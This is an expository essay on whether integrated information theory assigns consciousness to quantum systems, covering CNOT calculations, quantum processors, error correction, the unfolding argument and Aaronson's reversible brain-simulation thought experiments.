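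On the cause side, C and the output pair each specify 1 ibit. D = 1 means only that the two inputs differed, so the input states 01 and 10 each have a probability of 1/2, compared with 1/4 by chance. D specifies 0.5 ibits because the intrinsic difference uses the term for only one of these states. Relative entropy would sum both terms and give 1 bit. These values all match the classical gate's, as the authors intended.

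The input +0 has no classical counterpart. The gate turns it into the Bell state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, in which the two qubits are maximally entangled. Neither input qubit alone specifies any effect, and neither output qubit alone specifies any cause. The input pair and the output pair each have a φ of 2 ibits, twice the value for the input 10, because any permitted cut now leaves the output completely random.

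A second CNOT turns the Bell state back into +0, and again only the pairs contribute integrated information. By this measure, the step that removes the entanglement has as much integrated information as the step that created it.

The gate leaves the input |0+⟩ unchanged because the control qubit is 0, and flipping the target qubit would not change |+⟩. Only single qubits specify causes and effects, and the pairs reduce completely to their individual qubits.

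| Input | Output | φ of effects (ibits) | φ of causes (ibits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | A: 1, AB: 1 | C: 1, D: 0.5, CD: 1 |
| +0 | Bell state | AB: 2 | CD: 2 |
| 0+ | 0+ | A: 1, B: 1 | C: 1, D: 1 |
| 00 or 11, evenly mixed | 00 or 10, evenly mixed | AB: 1 | D: 0.5 |

The last row of the table is especially relevant to the claim that experience needs decoherence. A Bell pair becomes an even mixture of 00 and 11 when something in its surroundings records which alternative it is in. An intact Bell pair that enters the gate specifies an effect of 2 ibits. After decoherence, the effect is only 1 ibit, and the only remaining cause is the one D specifies, at 0.5 ibits. In this example, decoherence reduces the qubits' integrated information.

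Albantakis and colleagues also include the surroundings in the analysis, as a third qubit entangled with the other two. In this larger system, they still find the pair's cause and effect, along with further causes and effects that span all three qubits.

Entangled states have irreducible structure even when nothing happens to them. The authors showed this by replacing the gate with the identity operator and comparing two entangled states of three qubits. The GHZ state, (|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2, specifies only one constraint on itself, involving all three qubits. Any two of its qubits, taken without the third, are unentangled. The W state, (|001⟩ + |010⟩ + |100⟩)/√3, keeps some entanglement in every pair, and the analysis finds constraints on single qubits, pairs and all three together. Three unentangled qubits in definite states specify only single-qubit constraints.

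This result is awkward for a theory about causal power, since the identity operator makes no qubit act on another. The authors describe the structure as "due to entanglement" and add that integration does not require entanglement in IIT.

### A direction in time without irreversibility

For the input 10, the causes and effects of CNOT do not mirror each other, even though the gate is its own inverse. B = 0 specifies no effect by itself, but D = 1 specifies a cause of 0.5 ibits.

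The raw calculations mirror each other. If B is 0 and A is random, the output is 00 or 11. Going backwards, if D is 1 and C is random, the input was 01 or 10. In both cases the two alternatives are equally likely and the qubits are perfectly correlated. The forward analysis discards the correlation because its common cause, A, is outside the mechanism, but the backward analysis keeps it because what we learn from D is precisely that the inputs differed.

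This rests on IIT's assumption that separate units are independent once their past is fixed. The reverse does not hold, because two independent inputs can become correlated once one learns their joint result. The formalism is therefore asymmetric in time, even for unitary gates and reversible classical ones. The asymmetry comes from the theory's concept of a cause and does not require entropy or heat. Someone who thinks experience must have a direction in time could find one in IIT without giving up reversibility.

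### Why measurement causes trouble

The formalism has difficulty with measurement, which many opponents of unitary consciousness consider essential. Before a measurement, one can still calculate effects, because the possible outcomes form a mixture with known probabilities. After the measurement, the qubit is in a particular state, and one needs to know what that state specifies about the past.

If the measurement found 0, the qubit may have been in |0⟩ beforehand, in |+⟩, or in any of infinitely many other superpositions with a |0⟩ component. A measurement has no inverse, so U† isn't available. For an irreversible classical gate, Bayes' rule gives each of the finitely many past states a probability. Albantakis and colleagues know of no method for doing the same with the quantum states before a measurement.

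The answer also depends on what a measurement is. If collapse is real and spontaneous, the state afterwards specifies almost no cause. It may specify much more if the outcome is fixed in advance by hidden variables, which are facts that the quantum state leaves out. Interpretations without collapse avoid this problem but raise the question of whether the formulas can be applied within a single branch of the universal state.

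The authors conclude, against the usual intuition, that quantum systems are "poor substrates for consciousness" if quantum states after collapse specify little or nothing about their past. Since φ is the smaller of the cause and effect values, a strong effect cannot make up for a missing cause.

Collapse could still help consciousness at a larger scale. Only the description with the highest φ counts, so if collapse keeps φ low at the quantum level, a description in terms of neurons could have the highest value. On this reasoning, unitary evolution might prevent ordinary consciousness by giving the microscopic level more integrated information than the neural level, which is close to the opposite of the claim that unitary systems have none.

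It is not entirely clear how far the formalism extends beyond unitary gates. The original paper describes it as currently limited to reversible, unitary transformations. Later that year, Albantakis, Prentner and Durham (2023) wrote in *Reply to Rourk, C.*, a response to a comment by Chris Rourk, that it applies quite generally to CPTP maps, a class of quantum processes that includes noise and decoherence. Their formula for effects accepts any such map, but their formula for causes requires U† to be an inverse, so it is safer to describe φ as limited to unitary transformations.

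### An earlier measure for whole networks

Starting from IIT 3.0, Zanardi, Tomka and Campos Venuti (2018) had already gone further in one respect by defining a Φ for an entire quantum network in *Towards Quantum Integrated Information Theory*. They were interested in quantum information and phases of matter, and said they were not trying to explain quantum features of consciousness.

Effects are found by applying the network's evolution, and causes by applying its dual, which for a unitary network is U†. States are compared by trace distance, which is 0 for identical states and 1 for perfectly distinguishable ones. Every mechanism with an irreducible cause and effect contributes to a "conceptual structure". One then cuts the network in two, replaces each half's input from the other with noise, and works out the conceptual structure again. Φ is the distance between the two structures for the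 cut that changes the structure least.

They calculate Φ for a SWAP gate on two unentangled qubits, the quantum form of the dyad. Each qubit determines the other's next state, and the distance between a determined qubit and a random one is 1/2, so each has a φ of 1/2. The pair adds no further φ. Cutting the network destroys both contributions, and Φ comes to 1/2. The units of measurement differ from IIT 4.0's, but the dyad has the same structure in both, with two irreducible single elements and no irreducible pair.

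| Network of qubits | Starting state | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Unentangled | 0 |
| Identity on two qubits | Bell state | 3/4 |
| SWAP of two qubits | Unentangled | 1/2 |
| Values passed around one ring of three or more | Unentangled | 3/4 |
| Values passed around several separate rings | Unentangled | 0 |
| Interactions between pairs of qubits | All 0 | Grows as a power of the number of qubits |
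| One interaction involving all n qubits at once | All in \|+⟩ | Grows roughly as 2ⁿ |

All the networks in the table are unitary, and their Φ ranges from zero to exponentially large. For the last network, with n qubits, the paper's bounds guarantee a Φ of at least (2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1)/4 when the interaction runs for a suitable time, which is about 131,000 for 20 qubits. The result for pairwise interactions is less certain because it rests on what Zanardi and colleagues call preliminary numerical results, in which Φ grew roughly as n to the power 2.4 for a ring and 2.0 for a fully connected network.

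More entanglement does not always mean more integrated information. A typical random unitary operator entangles a large network so thoroughly that any small group of qubits looks completely random. The network's mechanisms then specify almost nothing about such a group, and the integrated information over it shrinks exponentially as the network grows.

If the interaction in a SWAP gate stops halfway, the resulting partial SWAP leaves the network in a superposition of having swapped the qubits' states and having left them in place. Around this halfway point, each qubit's core cause and effect spread over both qubits, and Φ jumps to a higher level. Zanardi and colleagues attribute the jump to an interference term, which would vanish if the network swapped the states or left them in place at random.

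Their definitions, which require only that a completely random state stays completely random, also cover some irreversible processes. Suppose that both qubits of the dyad decohere after every SWAP, keeping their probabilities of 0 and 1 but losing all interference. If each qubit starts as 0 or 1, the decoherence has no effect and Φ stays at 1/2. If both start in |+⟩, each becomes completely random, neither specifies anything about the other, and Φ falls to zero.

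In *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*, Kleiner and Tull (2020) showed that this formalism and classical IIT 3.0 are both special cases of one general mathematical scheme. Albantakis and colleagues accept that the formalism captures the higher-level structure of IIT 3.0, but object that it does not give the classical values for classical inputs. They also consider the trace distance suited to an experimenter telling two states apart from outside, whereas IIT concerns what a system specifies for itself.

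Their most specific criticism concerns the multiplication rule, which Zanardi and colleagues dropped because of the role of entanglement in quantum theory. Without the rule, B = 0 in the CNOT example has an irreducible effect of 1/2 on the two outputs together, which comes entirely from the correlation that A's randomness creates. Dropping the rule also makes the earlier measure symmetric in time. Because no correlations are discarded on the effect side, causes and effects are calculated in the same way, and a network has the same Φ as its reverse for a given state.

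The criticism matters for comparing a quantum processor with a brain, because values from the two formalisms have no common scale. It matters less for the purposes of Zanardi and colleagues, who stressed that their quantum extension was only one of several possible. David Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen later used this extension in a theory of collapse, in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function* (2021).

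### What a verdict on a whole quantum system would need

Albantakis and colleagues expect that their formalism could be extended to system φ and Φ. Until someone extends it, it cannot be used to identify a conscious quantum system, even in a two-qubit example.

The classical result does not settle the system φ of a quantum CNOT in a loop. The repeated classical CNOT has a system φ of zero because its target never affects its control, but this argument fails with qubits. If A starts in |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2 and B in |+⟩, the roles reverse, so B specifies an effect of 1 ibit and A alone specifies none. Other inputs, such as +0, give effects that belong only to the pair.

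A loop also needs units that persist over time. Classical IIT treats a neuron or transistor as the same unit from one step to the next, but McQueen and colleagues are unsure whether qubits keep their identity in this way. For example, two photons could carry a dyad's values and trade places at every step. If the units are the positions, they exchange values and form a dyad, but if the units are the photons, each keeps its own value, like the two self-copying bits whose φ as a pair is zero. The authors choose the positions, which they call channels, but the physics alone does not require that choice.

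The φ values of a system's mechanisms also depend on how the system is divided into qubits, because the same overall quantum state can be entangled under one division and unentangled under another. The 2023 paper starts from a given division without explaining how to find the right one.

IIT's information postulate requires a system in a specific state to have a specific cause and effect. But a system entangled with its surroundings is in a mixed state, so it has no fully determined state of its own. The authors leave undecided whether mixed states can satisfy the postulate. If they cannot, decoherence would disqualify the very systems that it supposedly makes conscious, at least at the quantum level of description. If they can, the theory still needs an account of how an indefinite state meets the postulate.

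A quantum circuit also needs extra qubits to make gates such as AND reversible. Under IIT, we cannot ignore these qubits just because a programmer has no interest in them, and we usually cannot treat them as a fixed background either. A quantum circuit that computes the same function as a classical network will therefore usually have a different causal structure, so the network's Φ, whether high or zero, does not carry over to the circuit. CNOT avoids this problem only because its classical version is already reversible.

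The more recent *Integrated Information in Relational Quantum Dynamics (RQD)* (2025) uses IIT more loosely. It proposes to quantify awareness by combining Φ with quantum mutual information, which measures all the correlations between two systems. Mutual information falls from 2 bits for a Bell pair to 1 bit after the pair decoheres, so decoherence does not increase this component of the measure. Mutual information alone also cannot show whether a system integrates the information it has acquired, which is why the proposal adds Φ.

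*A remark on quantum measuring systems and the holographic principle* (2024) comes closer to the claim that unitary systems have no integrated information. It links a measuring system's complete loss of capacity for integrated information to its evolution becoming unitary. The link is part of a speculative account of measurement in which a "subject" reads quantum events. As a general statement about IIT's formulas, it would be false, because unitary gates have positive values in both quantum formalisms.

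As of March 2026, McQueen and colleagues leave the interpretation of a superposed dyad to a more general IIT, "once properly developed". Anyone developing that theory would have to decide whether to include the 2025 revision by Mayner and colleagues, which requires some uncertainty in a system's next state. A unitary operator takes a fully determined quantum state to another with probability 1. If the revised formula carried over unchanged, an isolated computer in such a state would have a system φ of zero at the level of its qubits. Decoherence could then raise φ by making the next state uncertain, but so could a coarser description of the computer, even if the computer stayed perfectly isolated.

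## A working quantum processor and its control electronics

In a superconducting quantum processor, the qubits are small circuits on a chip that a refrigerator keeps at about 10 millikelvin, a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero. Cables connect the chip to racks of ordinary electronics at room temperature. A gate is an operation on the qubits, not a component of the chip. To apply one, the electronics send a shaped pulse down a cable, and for a few tens of nanoseconds the pulse makes particular qubits change or interact.

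An IIT analysis has to start from a set of units. For a quantum processor, these could be the qubits alone, the qubits together with the control electronics, or the logical qubits, each of which an error-correcting code spreads over many physical qubits. IIT's published work on computers doesn't specify which to use. *Only what exists can cause* (2022), an essay on free will that applies the theory to digital computers, sets quantum computers aside in a footnote.

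### Gates imposed from outside

The feedback dyad keeps one transition probability matrix for as long as it exists, because its wires are part of it. The matrix for two qubits on a chip changes with the control pulses. The qubits exchange values during a SWAP pulse, one controls the other during a CNOT pulse, and each keeps its value between pulses.

A small classical model shows how much this matters. Let A and B be two bits, and let a control bit C alternate between 0 and 1. When C is 1, A and B swap values at the next step, and when C is 0, they keep their values. The three-bit system is reversible, because C's current value is enough to work out whether the last step was a swap, but its system φ is zero. C affects A and B, but neither of them affects C, so cutting any influence from A and B to C changes nothing.

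When A and B are analysed as a pair without C, IIT 4.0 treats C as a background condition. C's present value fixes the rule for the pair's effects, and its previous value, inferred from the present state, fixes the rule for the causes. If C is 1, the bits swap in the next step, so the effect side is the same as for the dyad. But C was 0 a step earlier, so neither bit affected the other in the last step, and cutting the pair makes no difference on the cause side. Since φ is the smaller of the two values, it is zero. If C is 0, the bits swapped in the last step but will not swap in the next, so the effect value is zero and φ is zero again. Under IIT 4.0, two bits that swap at every step are therefore a conscious system, but they would not be one if they swapped only at every other step, at least on this time scale.

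The qualification is needed because IIT also compares time scales. If two steps are treated as one, the net effect is always a single swap, and at that scale the pair may count as a dyad after all. This works only because the schedule repeats. A useful quantum program applies different gates to different qubits as it proceeds, so there may be no way to group its steps into longer ones that all follow the same rule.

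Comparing a chip's control pulses to a brain's sensory input is a weak defense of the claim that quantum chips can be conscious. IIT does treat input from outside the brain as background without declaring the brain unconscious. But sensory input changes what neurons do, and the synapses between them remain when it stops, whereas an ideal chip has no interactions left between its qubits when the pulses stop.

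### IIT on ordinary computers

The control electronics are an ordinary digital computer, and IIT's proponents have a settled view that such a computer can do exactly what another system does without having the same experience. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) consider pairs of systems built from simple Boolean units, where one is a basic stored-program computer that simulates the other with full functional equivalence. They conclude that the two can differ in experience whatever function the simulated system performs.

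*Only what exists can cause* describes one such pair. The simulated system has four logic gates, which form a single complex with positive φ and many causes and effects. The computer that reproduces its behaviour has 117 gates. As a whole it has a φ of zero, although small parts of it, such as the memory registers and the clock, have positive values. The structures that these parts specify are trivial and would be the same whichever system the computer was simulating. Tononi and Koch had already concluded in 2014 that a digital computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience next to nothing.

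A lack of feedback is not the reason, since *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) acknowledges that digital computers are "not strictly feedforward". The paper contrasts their modular, engineered architecture with the densely interconnected cortex. A silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to that of a natural brain would be conscious in the same sense as a person.

Part of this also applies to quantum computers. If one simulated a brain, its Φ under IIT would depend on its hardware, and reproducing the brain's behaviour would not by itself give it the brain's Φ. However, the result of zero for the whole machine depends on how the 117 gates connect, so it does not directly apply to a chip of coupled qubits. The independence from the program does not automatically carry over either. In the stored-program computer, a new program changes the contents of the memory but not the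 wiring. On a quantum chip, the program determines which qubits interact and when, so the causal relations among the qubits depend on what the machine is simulating.

If one counts the electronics as part of the system, the pulses come from inside it. But suppose the electronics play a fixed list of pulses and read out the qubits only at the end. During the computation, influence runs only from the electronics to the qubits. Cutting the connection from the qubits to the electronics therefore changes nothing, so φ is zero for the combined system, as it was for A, B and C.

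### The claim that random circuits are highly conscious

Neven, Read and Rees (2021), in *Do Robots powered by a Quantum Processor have the Freedom to swerve?*, reach a far more generous conclusion. Hartmut Neven works at Google Quantum AI. The essay proposes an "animat", an artificial creature with a quantum processor. The animat's first module sets all its qubits to 0, runs a circuit and measures the qubits to get a string of bits. It then adjusts the circuit's gates to make that string slightly more likely next time, and repeats this about a million times.

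The paper applies IIT to this module. Random quantum circuits scramble information almost as thoroughly as possible, so if one divides the measured bits into two sets, X and Y, the conditional entropy H(X|Y) is very high. The paper concludes from this that the integrated information is near its maximum and that proponents of IIT "would have to conclude" that the system is highly conscious.

The inference runs the wrong way. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains about X once one knows Y, so a high value means that Y reveals little about X. What the two sets share is the mutual information,

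I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Two coins tossed separately have a conditional entropy of 1 bit, the highest possible, and a mutual information of 0. Gluing them together so that they always match lowers the conditional entropy to 0 and raises the mutual information to 1 bit. By the essay's reasoning, the separate coins would be the integrated pair. Yet Neven and colleagues themselves describe integrated information as the degree to which the bits in one part determine the bits in the other.

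The information shared between two halves of a random circuit's output can be calculated, because the probabilities of its output strings follow the Porter–Thomas distribution. With 100 qubits split into two halves, H(X) is almost exactly 50 bits and H(X|Y) is about 49.4 bits, so the halves share about 0.6 bits. This figure hardly changes for larger circuits.

The mistake may come from Aaronson's post on IIT, which the essay cites. Aaronson describes Φ as the mutual information between one part's inputs and the other part's outputs, minimized over all ways of dividing a system in two. His simplified version uses an entropy, but that entropy comes only from one part's random inputs, so it fairly measures that part's influence on the other. In the animat, every qubit starts at 0, so the inputs don't vary. The randomness comes from the final measurement, so the entropy of the output doesn't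 show how one part influences another.

A better argument for a high value is based on entanglement before the measurement. The halves of a typical random state are almost maximally entangled, so the quantum conditional entropy is about −50 bits. The halves are therefore strongly correlated, but the essay's argument requires a positive conditional entropy. Entanglement also does not guarantee integration, as Zanardi and colleagues' study of random operators shows.

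A single run of the circuit also has no feedback, because the qubits go only once from preparation to measurement. The animat has a feedback loop, since each measured string changes the gates for the next run, but that loop passes through the electronics and is not part of the entropy argument. The Φ of such a machine is unknown.

Neven and colleagues doubt that anyone could check such a value. In their example, even if someone calculated a Φ of 1000 for an aeroplane's autopilot, no measurement could confirm that the autopilot was conscious to that degree.

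### Circuit diagrams and the unfolding argument

In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) turn a similar doubt into a dilemma for IIT and every other theory that identifies consciousness with a causal structure. A recurrent network (one with feedback loops) that runs for a limited time can be replaced by a stack of copies, one for each time step, with each copy feeding the next. Signals pass through the stack only once, so its φ is zero, but every input still leads to the same output. The stack needs many more units than the original network.

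The argument has four premises:

1. Consciousness science relies on subjective reports, or on physical measurements that track them.
2. For any recurrent system there is a feed-forward system with the same inputs and outputs, and vice versa.
3. Experiments based on such measurements cannot distinguish two systems with the same inputs and outputs.
4. Nobody may treat brain activity as a sign of consciousness in advance, because its relation to consciousness is what the science is trying to discover.

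For every system whose reports support IIT, there is then another that gives identical reports but has the wrong φ. If the reports count as evidence, IIT is false. Its defenders can insist that the unfolded system is unconscious whatever it reports, but their only reason is IIT itself, and Doerig and colleagues conclude that in that case the theory is outside science.

IIT's supporters accept that such pairs exist. Albantakis and colleagues present three systems, each with three binary units, that count coins in the same way and have equivalent global dynamics. One of them has a φ of zero because unit A sends signals to B and C but receives none from them. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) rebuilds a three-gate feedback circuit with positive Φ in feed-forward form. This method doesn't require a separate copy of the circuit for every step,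 as unfolding in time does.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Researchers can develop a theory using people whose reports they have reason to trust, and then apply it to the internal workings of other systems. If that is illegitimate, the problem extends well beyond IIT, because almost any mechanism a theory proposes could be replaced by a different one that produces the same reports. The argument does establish the narrower point that nobody can learn a quantum processor's φ from its output.

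Functionalists, who hold that the right computation suffices for consciousness, can still distinguish a recurrent system from its unfolded copy. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, revise their own earlier theory to do so. The earlier theory identified a system's states by their future outputs under every possible input, which made lookup tables and unfolded networks equivalent to the systems they reproduced. The revised theory also compares what happens when someone intervenes on the internal parts, which can differ between these systems.

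A quantum circuit diagram looks like an unfolded network. Each horizontal line stands for a qubit, time runs from left to right, and no line turns back. Because the diagram shows operations over time, its lack of loops does not show that the processor is a feed-forward system with a φ of zero. Ten steps of the feedback dyad, drawn in the same style, would be two lines that cross ten times, also without a loop. On a superconducting chip, the left and right ends of a line are the same physical circuit at different times. Its state can affect a neighbouring qubit in one gate, and the neighbour can affect it in return a few gates later.

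An optical processor can match the drawing, with photons passing through a series of fixed gates and never returning to the same one. A chip and an optical processor could apply the same unitary operator to the same input and give the same answers, yet under IIT the optical device would have a system φ of zero, while the chip's system φ remains an open question. Each device has one of the dyad's two relevant features. The optical gates are permanent, but signals never return to them. The chip's qubits persist and can influence one another in both directions, but only when a pulse arrives.

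### What error correction discards

The discussion so far has assumed perfect qubits. Real qubits leak information into their surroundings, and those that Neven and colleagues described in 2021 stayed coherent for about 25 microseconds. Any long computation therefore needs error correction.

The simplest code stores one logical qubit in three physical ones, as a|000⟩ + b|111⟩. The electronics don't measure the qubits individually. They measure parities, which reveal only whether qubits 1 and 2 agree and whether qubits 2 and 3 agree. If noise flips qubit 1, the state becomes a|100⟩ + b|011⟩. In both alternatives the first pair now disagrees and the second pair agrees. The results identify qubit 1 as the faulty one and reveal nothing about a or b, so the superposition survives and a corrective flip restores it. (Practical codes also correct errors that affect only the interference between 0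 and 1.)

The error-correction cycle leaves the logical qubit unchanged, so the logical computation can be unitary even though the physical process is not. Four situations, one without an error and three with a single flip, all end in the same corrected state. This map is many-to-one, like the AND gate, so the information about which error occurred must leave the corrected qubits. In most designs, extra qubits record it, the electronics read them out, and a reset returns them to 0 for the next cycle.

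Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2025), in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, ran this process on a chip called Willow. One logical qubit occupied 101 physical qubits, of which 49 held the data and 48 measured parities, and each cycle took 1.1 microseconds. Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit at 10 millikelvin is

kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 0.01 × 0.693 ≈ 10⁻²⁵ joules.

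If every parity result were completely random, the chip would have to discard about 44 million bits per second, which would dissipate at least roughly 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ watts. Neven and colleagues gave different figures in 2021, about 500 measured qubits out of 1,000 and a cycle of 10 microseconds, which give nearly the same power, 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ watts.

The true minimum is lower because most parity results are predictable. Reilly and Lloyd give the entropy that an error of probability ε adds to a bit as

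ΔS = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂ (1 − ε),

when one counts it in bits. For an error rate of 1 per cent this is about 0.08 bits, so the minimum cost is 8 per cent of Landauer's figure for a full bit. In practice none of this is noticeable. A single operation of an ordinary transistor in the control racks, at about 10⁻¹⁶ joules, releases a billion times as much heat as the minimum for erasing one bit on the chip.

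Reilly and Lloyd point out that a machine could avoid discarding anything by keeping the noisy bits in its own memory. Reversible gates would then correct errors without measurement or reset. But the machine would need fresh blank qubits at every cycle, and the space required grows at least in proportion to the error rate times the number of steps. A fault-tolerant computer could therefore do without resets only for a limited time. At Willow's pace, without compressing the record, it would use about 44 million blank qubits per second.

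Error correction also changes the relation between the chip and its electronics. Neven and colleagues compare error correction to homeostasis, by which an organism keeps its internal state steady. Parity measurements serve as sensors, a decoder identifies the errors, and corrective gates fix them. With a fixed list of pulses, the combined system must have a φ of zero. When the qubits' results alter the pulses that the electronics send back, influence runs in both directions and φ can be above zero. A supporter of irreversibility might welcome this, since the loop appears together with measurement and reset. Under IIT, however, φ depends on the feedback and not on the heat produced.

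In many experiments, the decoder only records the corrections in software and someone applies them to the final results, so the feedback loop stays open. Even when the loop is closed, none of the information being computed passes around it, because the parity results contain information about errors but not about the logical state.

The same fact is awkward for Neven and colleagues' own theory. They conjecture that a system has an experience when decoherence leaves it in one classical configuration out of many. On this view, a closed unitary system has no experience, and every parity measurement is a conscious moment. But with a good error-correcting code, those measurements carry no information about the logical state, so what the supposed experiences were like would depend on the computer's faults rather than its calculation.

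### Logical qubits as the units

One might expect error correction to bind the physical qubits into a whole. A classical version of the three-qubit code suggests otherwise. Suppose that each of three bits takes the majority value of all three at every step, and that the present state is 000. This state has four possible predecessors, each with a probability of 1/4, and a chance level of 1/2. By IIT 4.0's formulas the cause information is

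1/4 × log₂ 2 = 0.25 ibits,

compared with 3 ibits for a reversible system of three bits. The cut is worse still. If noise replaces everything that one bit sends to the other two, each of them still receives two 0s, and the next state is still 000. The loss is zero, and so is φ. No smaller set does better. With one bit held at 0, the majority rule for the other two is AND, and the AND pair in state 00 has a φ of zero, as does a single bit on its own.

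The reason may count against consciousness in error-corrected computers generally. A code succeeds when a fault in one unit makes no difference to the rest, while φ is high when such a fault makes a large difference. This doesn't prove that every code has a low φ. The networks Aaronson had in mind when he wrote of error-correcting codes mix information thoroughly, but they do so when encoding a message, whereas the majority rule models how a machine removes errors from it.

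The alternative is to take the logical qubits as the units. Under IIT, this coarser description would be valid only if it had the highest φ. Kanai and Ma object to IIT's supporters usually starting from a computer's hardware elements. They argue that this choice comes from outside the system, and that a combination of elements could equally be a unit if it better captures the system's own organisation.

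A logical qubit is a good candidate for such a unit. Its value is stable, it responds lawfully when someone intervenes on it, and it is not stored in any single physical qubit. When the decoder keeps its corrections in software, the same chip state can represent a logical 0 or a logical 1, depending on what the software has recorded, so the unit has to include part of the electronics' memory.

Kanai and Ma also drop IIT's exclusion postulate, which allows experience at only one grain. On their view, a system might support experience at a coarse grain whether or not it does so at a finer one. A chip that measures, resets and gives off heat throughout could then still be conscious because of a unitary process at the logical level. But they have no rule for selecting the grain that matters, which they call an open problem.

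IIT has such a rule, and under the 2025 revision by Mayner and colleagues it is likely to count against logical qubits. The revised φ cannot exceed the uncertainty in a system's next state. Willow's logical qubit had an error rate of 0.143 per cent per cycle. If the revised formula carries over to qubits, a logical qubit storing a definite 0 or 1 has a φ of at most −log₂ 0.99857, or about 0.002 ibits, and each improvement in error correction lowers that limit.

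## A simulated brain that is run and then undone

Few people apart from IIT's defenders would look for a mind in a feedback dyad or a chip that stores one logical qubit, but a machine that simulates a whole human brain is a more serious candidate. In his 2014 IBM talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson imagined a quantum computer that simulates a brain and then runs the simulation backwards, and he suggested that such a machine might have no experiences at all. The talk is the fullest argument for the first version of the claim, that experience requires irreversible decoherence. Aaronson gave it half in jest, and he defended the idea because he thought people had neglected it, without claiming to know it was true.

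### Thinking and unthinking

Suppose that the operator U takes the simulated brain through one minute of thought, and a programmer wants to use the result inside a larger quantum algorithm. The intermediate results left in memory would act as a record of what the brain had been thinking, and branches of the superposition with different records can't interfere. So the programmer uses Bennett's uncomputation, copying out the answer, if there is one, and then applying U† to clear away the rest.

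Aaronson asks what, if anything, the brain experiences during the second minute. It might have the same thoughts and feelings again, or some reversed counterpart of them. Or there might be no experience in either minute, since U† cancels U.

He begins the talk with a joke he heard from the physicist John Preskill. People in the far future build a quantum computer with human-level intelligence and have it factor a huge number. They then ask whether it felt itself split into many copies or remained a single mind, since the answer would settle the interpretation of quantum mechanics. The computer replies that it might have known before, but now it can't remember. The joke is physically sound, because any memory of what one branch had been doing would have spoiled the interference that produced the factors.

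The idea that nothing was experienced because nothing changed overall is the weakest of the three answers. Someone who drives to the coast and back has still made the trip, even though their net displacement is zero. The feedback dyad is a similar case within IIT. SWAP is its own inverse, so running the dyad for ten steps and then undoing them is physically the same process as running it for twenty. Its Φ under IIT 4.0 is 4 at every step, because the calculation depends on the present state and the system's rule, not on the net effect of a program. The other integrated reversible pair in Griffith's table, in which one bit copies the other and the second takes the XOR of both, also follows the same rule backwards if the bits' names are swapped.

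A simulated brain is a harder case for IIT. The electronics must change the pulses they send to apply U†, and IIT's supporters would in any case analyse the hardware rather than the simulated brain. They might well deny that the machine has the brain's experiences in either minute, for reasons unrelated to reversal.

John Eastmond, a commenter on Aaronson's post, argued directly that a machine of this kind can't be conscious. It could alternate between U and U† forever without using energy. If it were conscious, it could ask itself what time it was. With infinitely many cycles, the probability of any particular answer would be zero, yet it must find itself at some particular time. Aaronson had already answered an earlier form of the argument by pointing out that it would also show that people are unconscious in an infinite universe where every brain has a number, and that the numbers need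 not all have equal weight. A simpler problem is that a machine that returns exactly to its starting state can't keep count of its cycles, so it has no way to ask which one it is in.

### The Vaidman brain

Aaronson's second case comes from a thought experiment associated with the physicist Lev Vaidman. A package may contain a bomb that explodes if anyone queries it, and the task is to find out whether the bomb is there without setting it off.

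The experimenter uses a control qubit in which |0⟩ means "don't query" and |1⟩ means "query". It starts in |0⟩, and each round rotates it slightly, so that after the first round its state is

√(1 − ε²) |0⟩ + ε |1⟩.

If there is no bomb, nothing disturbs the qubit and the small rotations add up, so after k rounds the amplitude of |1⟩ is about sin(kε). If there is a bomb, the "query" alternative leads to an explosion, which decoheres the superposition. With probability 1 − ε² there is no explosion, and the next round starts with the qubit back in |0⟩.

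With ε = 0.01, the chance of an explosion in a single round is ε² = 0.0001.

| Rounds | No bomb: probability of finding the qubit in \|1⟩ | Bomb: total probability of an explosion so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| 157 | almost exactly 1 | 0.016 |

After 157 rounds the experimenter measures the qubit. A result of 1 means there is no bomb, and a result of 0 means there is one, which the test had only a 1.6 per cent chance of setting off. This works because without a bomb the amplitudes from each round add up before they are squared, so the probability of measuring 1 at first grows with the square of the number of rounds, whereas with a bomb only the tiny probabilities of an explosion in each round add up.

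A simulated brain and a yes-or-no question can take the place of the bomb. In the "query" alternative, the computer runs the simulation, marks a fresh qubit if the answer is yes, and undoes the simulation. A "yes" has the same effect as the bomb, because the mark prevents the two alternatives from interfering. The experimenter therefore learns that the person would say yes, although the simulation has run with a total probability of less than 2 per cent. Aaronson asks whether anyone was conscious only in that small part of the quantum state, or whether the whole system was.

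The method makes little use of the simulation only when the answer is yes. If the answer is no, the amplitude of the "query" alternative keeps growing, and the simulation's probabilities of running in each of the 157 rounds add up to about 79. Anyone who counts experience by probability would have to say that a person who answers no has lived through the question the equivalent of about 79 times.

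A commenter called Stephen proposed a humane use for the method. To find out whether a policy would cause suffering, one could simulate the people it affects, but an accurate simulation might itself suffer. The experimenter could avoid this by setting up the method so that, if the answer is "they suffer", it can be learned with the simulation almost never running. Aaronson liked the proposal but listed some difficulties. Someone would have to decide how small ε should be, and whether it should be smaller if ten billion simulated people would suffer. Worse, a simulation might suffer fully in any branch where it runs, however small the branch's amplitude. The method would then replace one episode of suffering with 157.

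### What must be irreversible

Aaronson would avoid all these questions by requiring a conscious system to produce irreversible decoherence as an intrinsic part of its operation. The system would do this by continually amplifying microscopic fluctuations into stable, large-scale records that others could copy. If the brain meets this condition, it might do so when chance movements in an ion channel (a pore through which charged atoms enter a nerve cell) determine whether the cell fires, and the firing determines what the person says. Sound waves and reflected light then spread the result too widely for anyone to gather it up again.

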